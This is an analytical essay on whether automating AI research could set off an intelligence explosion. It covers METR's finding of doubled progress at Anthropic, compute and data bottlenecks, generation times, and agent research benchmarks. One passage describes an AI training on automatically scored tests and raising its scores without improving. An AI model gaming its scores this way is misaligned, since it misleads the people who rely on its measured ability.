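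People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, but that does not make people better at judging their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of its models, and found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence.

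Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's work. If AI lets every researcher design experiments three times as fast but the company can't run more experiments than before, progress will not triple.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR avoided this problem by looking at the models that Anthropic produced. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. In November 2026 they reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises this as two years of progress in one.

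METR concluded that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, AI would account for an increase of about 80 per cent. Most of that came from AI helping people, and there were only "some signs" that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

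Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, though METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Personal estimates can be far from the progress of a whole company. The rate of improvement was about twice as high, while self-reported productivity was 12 times as high and the amount of code was more than 45 times as large.

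Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. If the trend continues, thezvi thinks, fully recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

But progress can double in speed without any feedback loop. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in 2024, apparently because companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. METR thinks other causes also played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, so it may exaggerate the general improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

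A doubling also doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a loop with a strength of only 0.5 would eventually double a company's pace of progress if its staff and chips kept growing as before, since 1/(1 − 0.5) is 2. A stronger loop that had only just begun to take effect could produce the same doubling. The difference would become visible only over time, as the pace levelled off with the weaker loop and kept increasing with the stronger one.

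Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the public report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithms would stop further progress within the next 12 months, but it is not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic shared more details.

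## Computing power and time for AI experiments

A company that automated its AI research would not run short of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. AI agents use roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take a person a working day, so the chips could supply the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than current ones.

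All these researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Nobody can reliably tell from theory whether a change will improve an AI model, so researchers train a model with the change to find out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If 20 million researchers shared the same chips, each would have thousands of times less computing power for experiments than a researcher has today. The chips are their equivalent of Kelly's collider, and the question is how much more they could learn without adding chips.

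### Combining thought and chips

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Let *L* be cognitive labour and *K* experimental compute, and set both to 1 for the amounts a company has now. The pace of progress, compared with today's, is then

*(aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

where *a* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1, and *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) measures how easily one input replaces the other. Pure thinkism is the case where *a* is 0, because compute then drops out and progress depends on thought alone.

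The elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*), expresses the same thing on another scale. If *ρ* is negative, *σ* is below 1, and *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so with unlimited thought only the compute term remains. With *K* fixed at 1, progress can then never be more than *a*^(1/*ρ*) times as fast as today. If *a* is 0.5, the limit is 32 times (2^5) when *ρ* is −0.2 and just under 6 times (2^2.5) when *ρ* is −0.4.

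| *ρ* | *σ* | Pace with 1,000 times the thought | Pace with a million times the thought | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The value of *ρ* makes a modest difference at first and an enormous one later. Davidson and Houlden's estimate that 900 times as much thought would make progress about 8 times as fast falls between the rows for −0.2 and −0.4. At −0.2, more thought could still triple the pace after the first thousandfold increase, whereas at −0.4 that increase already provides nearly all the speed-up possible from more thought.

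Tom Davidson works through these cases in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI took the figure of −0.4 from a 2014 study of how easily machines replace workers in American factories, and concluded that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson says that estimates of *ρ* from across the economy, none of them from AI research, run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit anywhere from about 2 to 100 times.

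### What AI companies spent

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute easily replaces labour, a company should respond by buying much more compute per employee. More exactly, when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, the company should use *σ* per cent more compute per employee.

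Their baseline estimate of *σ* was 2.58, well above 1. At that value there would be no limit of the kind in the table, and an explosion would depend on the feedback condition, which compares the return to research with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. It therefore counts these frontier-sized experiments instead of units of computation. The estimate of *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, fell to −0.10. An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra frontier-sized experiments.

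The same data support opposite conclusions in the two models because computation became cheaper while frontier-sized experiments became more expensive. If the price of computation halves while the largest training runs become ten times bigger, for example, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. In both models, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on people. In the baseline model, compute was getting cheaper, but the companies bought so much more of it that its share of the budget rose, which suggests that it easily replaced people. In the second model, they spent a growing share on compute even though the experiments kept getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

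Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. They have better data for the baseline model, but taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the estimate of *σ*, which should not have happened if the baseline were right.

Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. By contrast, the 90 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues cite would mean nine times as much for experiments as for final training. The estimates of *σ* depend on the ratio staying constant over the years, but not on its value. The assumption weakens the second model most, because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed.

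Calculating compute prices another way lowers the baseline estimate from above 1 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means there would be a limit, though a high one, at about 325 times today's pace if *a* is 0.5. The second model's estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

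### Getting more out of the same chips

Davidson thinks compute would hold AI research back much less than it holds back a factory. One reason is that if better algorithms made training twice as efficient, researchers could run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. This would not help in Whitfill and Wu's second model. There, the company would also use the better algorithms to train a more capable AI, so a frontier-size experiment would use as much of its computing power as before.

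Davidson replies that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer frontier-sized experiments, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is good evidence that algorithmic progress did not depend only on such experiments. But the number of researchers also grew quickly over those years, and the extra researchers may have made up for the missing experiments.

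Researchers could also learn more from small experiments. They often try ideas on very small models, and if an experiment at a thousandth of frontier size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that such a fixed gain would not change whether an intelligence explosion happens. To change that, researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will perform.

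Davidson adds that a huge supply of AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and make every piece of code more efficient. They might also be smarter than people, whereas economists' estimates of *ρ* cover only the effect of adding more workers. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher, and the median answer was six times. If these guesses are right, *ρ* cannot be as low as −0.4 with *a* at 0.5, because those values would limit the speedup to less than six times, even with an unlimited number of superhuman researchers.

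Davidson finds any limit below 10 implausible and is doubtful about limits below 30, so he expects *ρ* to lie between −0.2 and 0. He infers this range from his sense of what so much thought could achieve, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low limit.

He also doubts that the formula is suitable for AI research on this scale. The studies behind the estimates of *ρ* mostly compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Over that range, different values of *ρ* are almost impossible to tell apart. With *a* at 0.5, doubling the amount of thought speeds up progress by 41 per cent if *ρ* is 0 and by 38 per cent if it is −0.4. A millionfold increase speeds up progress 1,000 times if *ρ* is 0 and 5.6 times if it is −0.4.

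Estimates over longer periods also tend to put *ρ* closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that companies eventually reorganise their work around whatever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. He also argues that there may be several routes to better AI, and researchers need only one that uses little computing power. In theory, enough AI researchers could replace an experiment by doing its arithmetic in their heads, but they run on chips, so this would use far more computing power than the experiment.

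Davidson concludes that compute probably won't stop a software intelligence explosion early on but could well stop it later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software advances alone will, in under a year, improve a company's AI as much as having 100,000 times the training compute would.

### When there is no hard limit

Davidson believes that if *ρ* were 0, the returns to AI research would be comfortably high enough for an explosion. But even without a hard limit, a fixed stock of chips can weaken the feedback loop enough to stop it accelerating. When *ρ* is 0, the formula turns into

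*K^a × L^(1 − a)*

and the result depends on *a*. A company that spends its money well will spend a share on each input roughly equal to that input's weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for the rest, *a* is about two-thirds, and a million times as much thought makes progress 100 times as fast instead of 1,000.

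More importantly, doubling the thinking alone now raises research effort by only 26 per cent, so the return to thinking is a third of what it would be if the chips doubled too. Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of the return to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI. Dividing these by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, well below the 1 that an explosion requires. Ho and Whitfill made this correction themselves, but Davidson and Houlden reduced the return by only a quarter to account for the same problem.

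The original estimates are very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 0.4 to 2.7 for one of the three areas. The estimates may also be too low, because they leave out most improvements made after the main training run, and because a much smarter researcher may achieve more than any number of ordinary ones. But Ho and Whitfill's correction does not depend on an exact value of *ρ*, so it is still a serious objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion.

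### Improvements that only pay off at large scale

Many past gains in AI efficiency may have come from using more chips, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually credit these gains to research. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed various improvements and measured how much more computation it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with published estimates for improvements they could not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

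They then trained transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, and LSTMs, the design transformers replaced, at many sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the gap kept widening in the same way, transformers would have been about 350 times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2023 models.

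A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in large models, contributed another factor of 3.7. The remaining improvements contributed a factor of about 2.6, for a total gain of roughly 3,360 times. The two changes that matter more in large models account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

These totals are extrapolated from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, objects that Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to about 100,000 times as much computation. They also did not test changes in training data or anything invented after 2023. The exact figures are therefore doubtful, though the gap between the two designs did widen within the experiments themselves.

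If the finding holds, efficiency can appear to improve without any new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that adopts one improvement, which makes transformers twice as efficient at any size, and then only trains larger models each year. Its algorithms remain twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, but they seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with model size. With a fixed stock of chips, this apparent progress would stop.

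Estimates of the return to research therefore credit researchers with progress that came partly from bigger training runs. Ho thinks this makes an explosion considerably less likely. But he also believes software has been improving about tenfold a year, not the threefold that many models assume, which makes an explosion more likely. Overall, he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in a year at about 15 per cent, near the bottom of Davidson's range. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that such algorithms can support a case for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

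Improvements that depend on scale are also hard to recognise in a small experiment, and a useless idea may look promising there. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Henry Josephson reports that his team at the University of Chicago reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the most important ones.

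A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* replied that if an idea's benefit changes predictably with model size, careful small experiments could reveal an idea that helps only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues' own work supports this, since they saw the transformer's growing advantage in models tens of thousands of times smaller than the leading ones.

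Such predictions can go wrong, as they did for the best balance between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI estimated this balance from a range of models and recommended too little data. A team at DeepMind corrected them in 2022. Later studies attributed the error to the small size of some of the models and to two mistakes in method. The OpenAI team had left some parameters out of its count and had used the same warm-up period for every training run. Better thinkers might have avoided both mistakes without more chips, but they would still have needed some large training runs to confirm their prediction.

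### How short a generation can get

More chips let researchers run more experiments side by side, but they don't make every experiment finish sooner. A large training run can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so researchers cannot do all the steps at once. The length of a run is the time per round in the formula for how long a problem takes.

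Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual models ignore these constraints. In those models, enough researchers can produce any amount of progress in any amount of time. But no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

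A million researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. AI researchers have an advantage because new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. He expects an explosion to proceed as usual only if methods for dividing up research improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows. If the methods improve somewhat more slowly, he expects a slower explosion, and if they improve much more slowly, he expects automation to make progress faster but not to keep accelerating it.

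The philosopher Toby Ord asks what the length of each round does to an intelligence explosion in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the generation time. If *T*₁ is the time for the first generation, *T*₂ the time for the second, and so on, the total is

*T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …*

Each generation improves AI by a finite amount, so AI can become infinitely capable by some date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it. Suppose the first generation takes a year and each one after that takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations then take two years in total. But if the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter, the total grows without limit. A million generations would take about fourteen years, and infinitely many would never be completed. So however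 large the improvement in each generation, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

Ord thinks a generation time near zero is very unlikely, because every kind of improvement probably takes some minimum time. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but useful changes of this kind soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades.

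Progress could still be very fast if each improvement took some minimum time. In the earlier example, an AI became 10 per cent faster at research with each improvement, so infinitely many improvements fitted into 22 months. If no improvement could take less than a week, the AI would reach that minimum after about 17 months. It would then gain 10 per cent every week, multiplying its research ability by about 140 in a year.

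Ord expects progress to follow roughly this pattern, speeding up as AI replaces people in the loop, then growing at a fast but steady rate, and finally levelling off. He warns that even a simple tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of progress into each year. He also suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times.

In Chan and colleagues' most optimistic calculation, which uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates without the correction for compute, fully automated research would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, and each later one takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The ninth takes about two weeks, but a large training run now takes months. AI researchers could keep up that pace only by improving existing models without retraining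 them from the start, or by making training much shorter. Chan and colleagues consider both possible but have no direct evidence of how far either could go.

### Experiments on research itself

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill argued that better evidence would do more to settle the debate than further modelling. They proposed giving researchers random amounts of compute and comparing their discoveries. If researchers with little compute found nearly as much as those with a lot, compute would be a weak bottleneck. They also wanted to test new algorithms in models of many sizes, to see how often success in a small model carries over to a large one. Another proposal was to measure how much past progress came from better data. They acknowledged that a test at frontier scale requires a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford.

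Nobody seems to have run the main experiment with human researchers. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still wanted AI companies to run a trial with random amounts of labour and compute, but noted that it would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents instead of people. It would be even cheaper for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would show which input is scarcer now. But they would be little help in predicting the effect of a millionfold increase in researchers, because a doubling has almost the same effect at very different values of *ρ*.

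Trammell proposes setting larger and larger teams of AI agents to work on one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see when extra agents begin to repeat one another's work. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that could support a related experiment on compute. An AI agent has a fixed budget to pay for everything it does, including generating data, training models and evaluating them, and training stops when the money runs out. Researchers can change the budget while keeping everything else the same.

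Tests with AI agents suggest that more compute helps, though agents often waste it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs by the same agent and model scored higher when they used more of their compute, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. This doesn't prove that the extra compute caused the higher scores, since an agent may carry on when its search is going well. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents usually stopped improving after about nine hours. After that, they used much of their compute on retries, debugging and experiments very similar to earlier ones.

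*MLS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the choice a researcher with limited chips must make. On five tasks about training language models, agents could normally run three full training runs. In a second version, they could divide the compute for the first two runs among experiments of any size. This gave them strictly more options, yet most of the five agents did worse. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its compute budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and did worse.

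Both models are several generations old, and better planning can help. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), an agent that planned which directions to pursue got better overall results on a set of coding problems, in fewer attempts, than one that did not. This is a small-scale example of the reduction in rounds that Anissimov hoped for.

*TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments and found that AI was improving faster than some forecasters had assumed. With the new estimate of this rate in a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, better judgement alone produced accelerating progress in 88 per cent of simulations, up from 51 per cent.

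*TasteVal* also considers how a company divides its research budget. If AI directed every experiment and the company spent nothing on human researchers, the feedback loop could sustain itself with almost any split between experiments and AI researchers. This holds only if the return to better researchers is above about 0.21, near the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues use. But if the company still spent a third of the budget on people, the loop could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30 per cent, and OpenAI's experiments in 2024 probably took more than that. The tests behind these estimates ran on a single chip and gave quick, reliable scores, whereas leading companies run many much larger experiments at once.

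## Training data and the skills of research

An AI company with enough chips can run experiments on AI itself. But today's models learn skills such as negotiating a contract or running a chemical plant from examples and practice, which chips alone don't provide. If Kelly's point about missing data also applies to practical skills, AI systems confined to a data centre could redesign themselves as fast as their chips allowed and still be poor at most of the work people do outside it.

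### A supply of real problems

Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that even if AI automates AI research, this would not quickly produce an AI better than people at everything. Nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, and he thinks the only supply is slow, laborious contact with the real world. In an example he takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, the only good test of whether an AI can run a restaurant is to let it run one. Customers may take weeks to decide whether to come back, however fast the AI thinks.

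Reed's evidence is that today's models are good at what they have practised and oddly bad at other things. Companies train them in reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks scored by a program. Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, says an engineer spends a week on each one, trying to correct a single failure. If practice at one task carried over easily to others, companies would not have to correct failures one at a time. Reed admits he may be underrating how well the training carries over.

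Reed argues that for most jobs the right training data do not exist, and that even a more efficient learner, which would need less practice, cannot learn from nothing. The internet is full of advice on running a company but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of chess games. Software is the exception, because people have put the work itself, the code, online.

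Reed is right that some practice has to follow reading, but "nothing" is too strong. Medical students learn a lot from textbooks before they treat anyone, though nobody lets them operate after only reading.

Reed also doubts that an AI could invent its own practice problems. It would need a way to tell whether it was improving, and automatic scores are unreliable. Software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, an automatically graded programming test. Under Goodhart's law, which gives the essay its title, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. An AI that trained itself on such tests could keep raising its scores without getting better at the work.

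Some data cannot exist in advance. Reed, borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that people reveal what they want through what they do in a market, so an AI can't simulate customers who have not yet made their choices. He gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the plan is useless about five minutes into the game. That shows the limits of planning alone, but a player who learned fast enough could drop the plan and still win. So a lot depends on whether AI researchers could invent such a fast learner inside a data centre. Reed doubts it, because they would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods.

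### Forethought's answers

In September 2026, Forethought took the other side in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, which considers four ways data could run short.

One worry is that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought agrees that this is true of today's algorithms, since current language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. But in a software intelligence explosion, AI researchers would first invent a much more efficient way to learn, which human learning shows is possible. The resulting AI would need no more examples of a job than a person does.

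The amount of training data has also grown enormously, and it can't keep growing at that rate. Forethought replies that better software, by definition, achieves the same ability with less computation and less data, and that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. It concedes that much of the past gain in efficiency may have come from better data rather than better algorithms, which would make the quality of data more important than the quantity.

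High-quality training data come largely from human experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples for its AI. Once AI is better than the experts, it can't improve by copying them. Forethought thinks AI could then produce examples better than its usual work by thinking longer, and could practise on problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. This takes more effort than copying experts, so progress would slow.

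AI would have a similar problem with its own inventions. Models learn about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, and very little from the paper that introduced it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist yet, so an AI that matched human researchers at working with transformers might do worse than them with the replacement. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. AI could write its own tutorials and practice problems, but models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing.

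Forethought expects the last two problems to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same factor. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50 per cent longer, the times become six months and one and a half months, and the second step is still four times as fast as the first.

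This works only if the factor stays the same, which Forethought argues for but cannot show. Suppose good examples get harder to produce the further AI moves beyond people, so that the first step takes 1.5 times as long and the second takes six times as long. Both steps then take six months, so progress does not accelerate. The factor could also shrink, as in a model Forethought describes where the difficulty eases once AI has passed the human level. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion, but this is a judgement, not a calculation.

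### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Forethought's answer about jobs assumes that a learning method developed on computer tasks would also work outside the data centre. Language models often do badly on tasks unlike the ones they trained on, but Forethought replies that people who see this as evidence against the assumption are confusing trained networks with learning algorithms. A trained network is a set of numbers that stores particular skills, and a learning algorithm is the procedure that works out those numbers from data. The algorithm can therefore work well on new tasks even when the networks it has already trained do not. For example, a network trained on chess is no good at Go, but the algorithm that trained it can train another network on Go.

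The distinction is sound, and AlphaZero is a clear example, since one algorithm mastered both games. But DeepMind gave AlphaZero the exact rules of each game, so it could play millions of games against itself and score every result correctly. AlphaZero shows that an algorithm can transfer between tasks that allow unlimited practice and perfect scoring, but most jobs allow neither.

Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 to translate text, and others have since used it for images, sound and robots. Each new use required a lot of new data. In 2020, a version for images did worse than older designs when researchers trained it on about a million pictures, and overtook them only when they used far more. The transformer is therefore good evidence that a design can transfer to new fields, but Forethought's argument also requires a learner that can manage with little data.

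Only people have shown both abilities. The human brain evolved for life on the savanna, yet it can learn string theory. Forethought points out that evolution did not select for this kind of transfer, whereas AI companies could measure it and aim for it. But Reed thinks a data centre lacks the varied practice that human ancestors got over millions of years of finding food, avoiding predators and dealing with one another.

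Researchers have tried a small version of evolution's search. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a program that searched for a good learning rule by trying it on many separate learners, each with a problem drawn from a varied set. Learners using a rule found on toy problems also learned to play some Atari video games well. The rule transferred to harder tasks, but both the toy problems and the games came with automatic scores.

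Forethought proposes a more demanding test. Researchers would develop a learning method on mathematics and code, then try it on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, government computer systems and a few physical tasks. Today's models fall well short of learning all of these with about as much practice as a person needs, but if the method did so, Reed's objection would be much weaker.

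### A thousand people for four months

Even a learner as efficient as a person needs some examples of each job. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras on their heads for four months, which gives

*1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years*

of experience, or about eight forty-year careers. Forethought rounds this down to 300 years. The American government's standard list has about 1,000 occupations, so recording all of them would take about a million people.

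The recordings would probably be enough for work where the same situations recur and the results appear quickly, such as bookkeeping, answering customers' calls or driving a lorry. A teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. But the teenager learns by making mistakes at the wheel, and a recording shows only what somebody else did, so an AI would still need some practice of its own after watching.

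Four months of recording is too short for many other jobs. If a manager's decision takes three years to succeed or fail, no recording will include both the decision and its result. Cameras that run from January to April will miss most European harvests. Any old records that companies have kept could fill some of these gaps.

Rare emergencies are a problem too. If a worker meets a certain kind of accident once in 1,000 years of work, the chance that the recordings include even one is

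*1 − e^(−333/1,000) ≈ 28 per cent*

Recording ten times as many people would raise this to about 96 per cent, but would not make slow results arrive any sooner.

Some jobs have fewer than 1,000 people doing them. Forethought accepts that if only one person does a job, AI would have to learn it by following that person like an apprentice. Companies may also refuse to hand over recordings of the skills that set them apart from competitors. Forethought is less certain about this than about how long recording would take.

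### How researchers learn judgement

Reed's essay mainly disputes what would happen after AI had automated AI research. He told Transformer that a shortage of data would also slow the automation itself. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks. People learn much of the skill involved on the job and never write it down. This is especially true of research taste, the judgement of which questions are worth asking, which results to trust and when to give up. A researcher who chooses a bad topic may take months to find out.

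Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering an AI's questions. He suspects that AI companies would need months of such recordings to start, and that their first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects delays like these to add several years to an AI take-off. But a software intelligence explosion doesn't depend on making new chips, so this example is less relevant to it than Reed's point about judgement.

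Forethought partly agrees. It writes that AI companies have plenty of examples of code but far fewer of good research taste, and that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. It is more optimistic about what happens afterwards, because AI companies do AI research themselves, so they can watch where their models go wrong and design practice to correct it. Reed similarly concedes in a footnote that Anthropic clearly benefits from being its own customer for coding tools.

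A reader commenting on Forethought's article raised a harder problem, which is that researchers have to keep developing taste in new subjects from only a few examples as AI research moves on. AI might therefore need to learn about as efficiently as a person before an intelligence explosion could start. Forethought expects AI to reach that efficiency during the explosion, so if the reader is right, the explosion would have to produce something it needs in order to start.

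A model can learn some research skills by practising on published papers. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes 310 tasks based on 100 papers, in which an agent has to reproduce a figure without seeing the original. Inherent used tasks of this kind to train Faraday, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday then reproduced figures more faithfully than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even in fields that Inherent had kept out of its training. But in each task, a person had already chosen a question that turned out to be worth a paper, and judgement matters most in making that choice.

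### A test on two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgement more directly, with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the main research question from a good unpublished paper, so it could not look up the answer. The people who had spent months on the question then graded the agent's work as if reviewing for a leading conference.

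They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main AI conferences. One examined the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other examined how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble a model's usual data. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in OpenClaw, an open-source program. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for running costs, extra money for experiments on graphics chips, and full web access.

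The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas got 2 and the one on tables got 1. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was 30 per cent.

The agents handled the engineering much better than the collaborators expected. They repaired broken chip set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in only for a bug in OpenClaw and a few practical matters. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had thought the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

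The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into trouble. In the study of personas, the agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. In the study of tables, it tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that the idea could not work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents had spent less than half of their $3,000 when they stopped.

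The agents also had good advice but did not use it well. Each could send drafts to a reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human graders found later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. One declared its work finished soon after another rejection, seven hours before the deadline.

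A reliable AI reviewer would matter for Reed's argument because companies could use it to separate good research from bad inside a data centre, and could train agents to satisfy it. But both papers were poor, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. They could find out by also giving it good papers written by humans.

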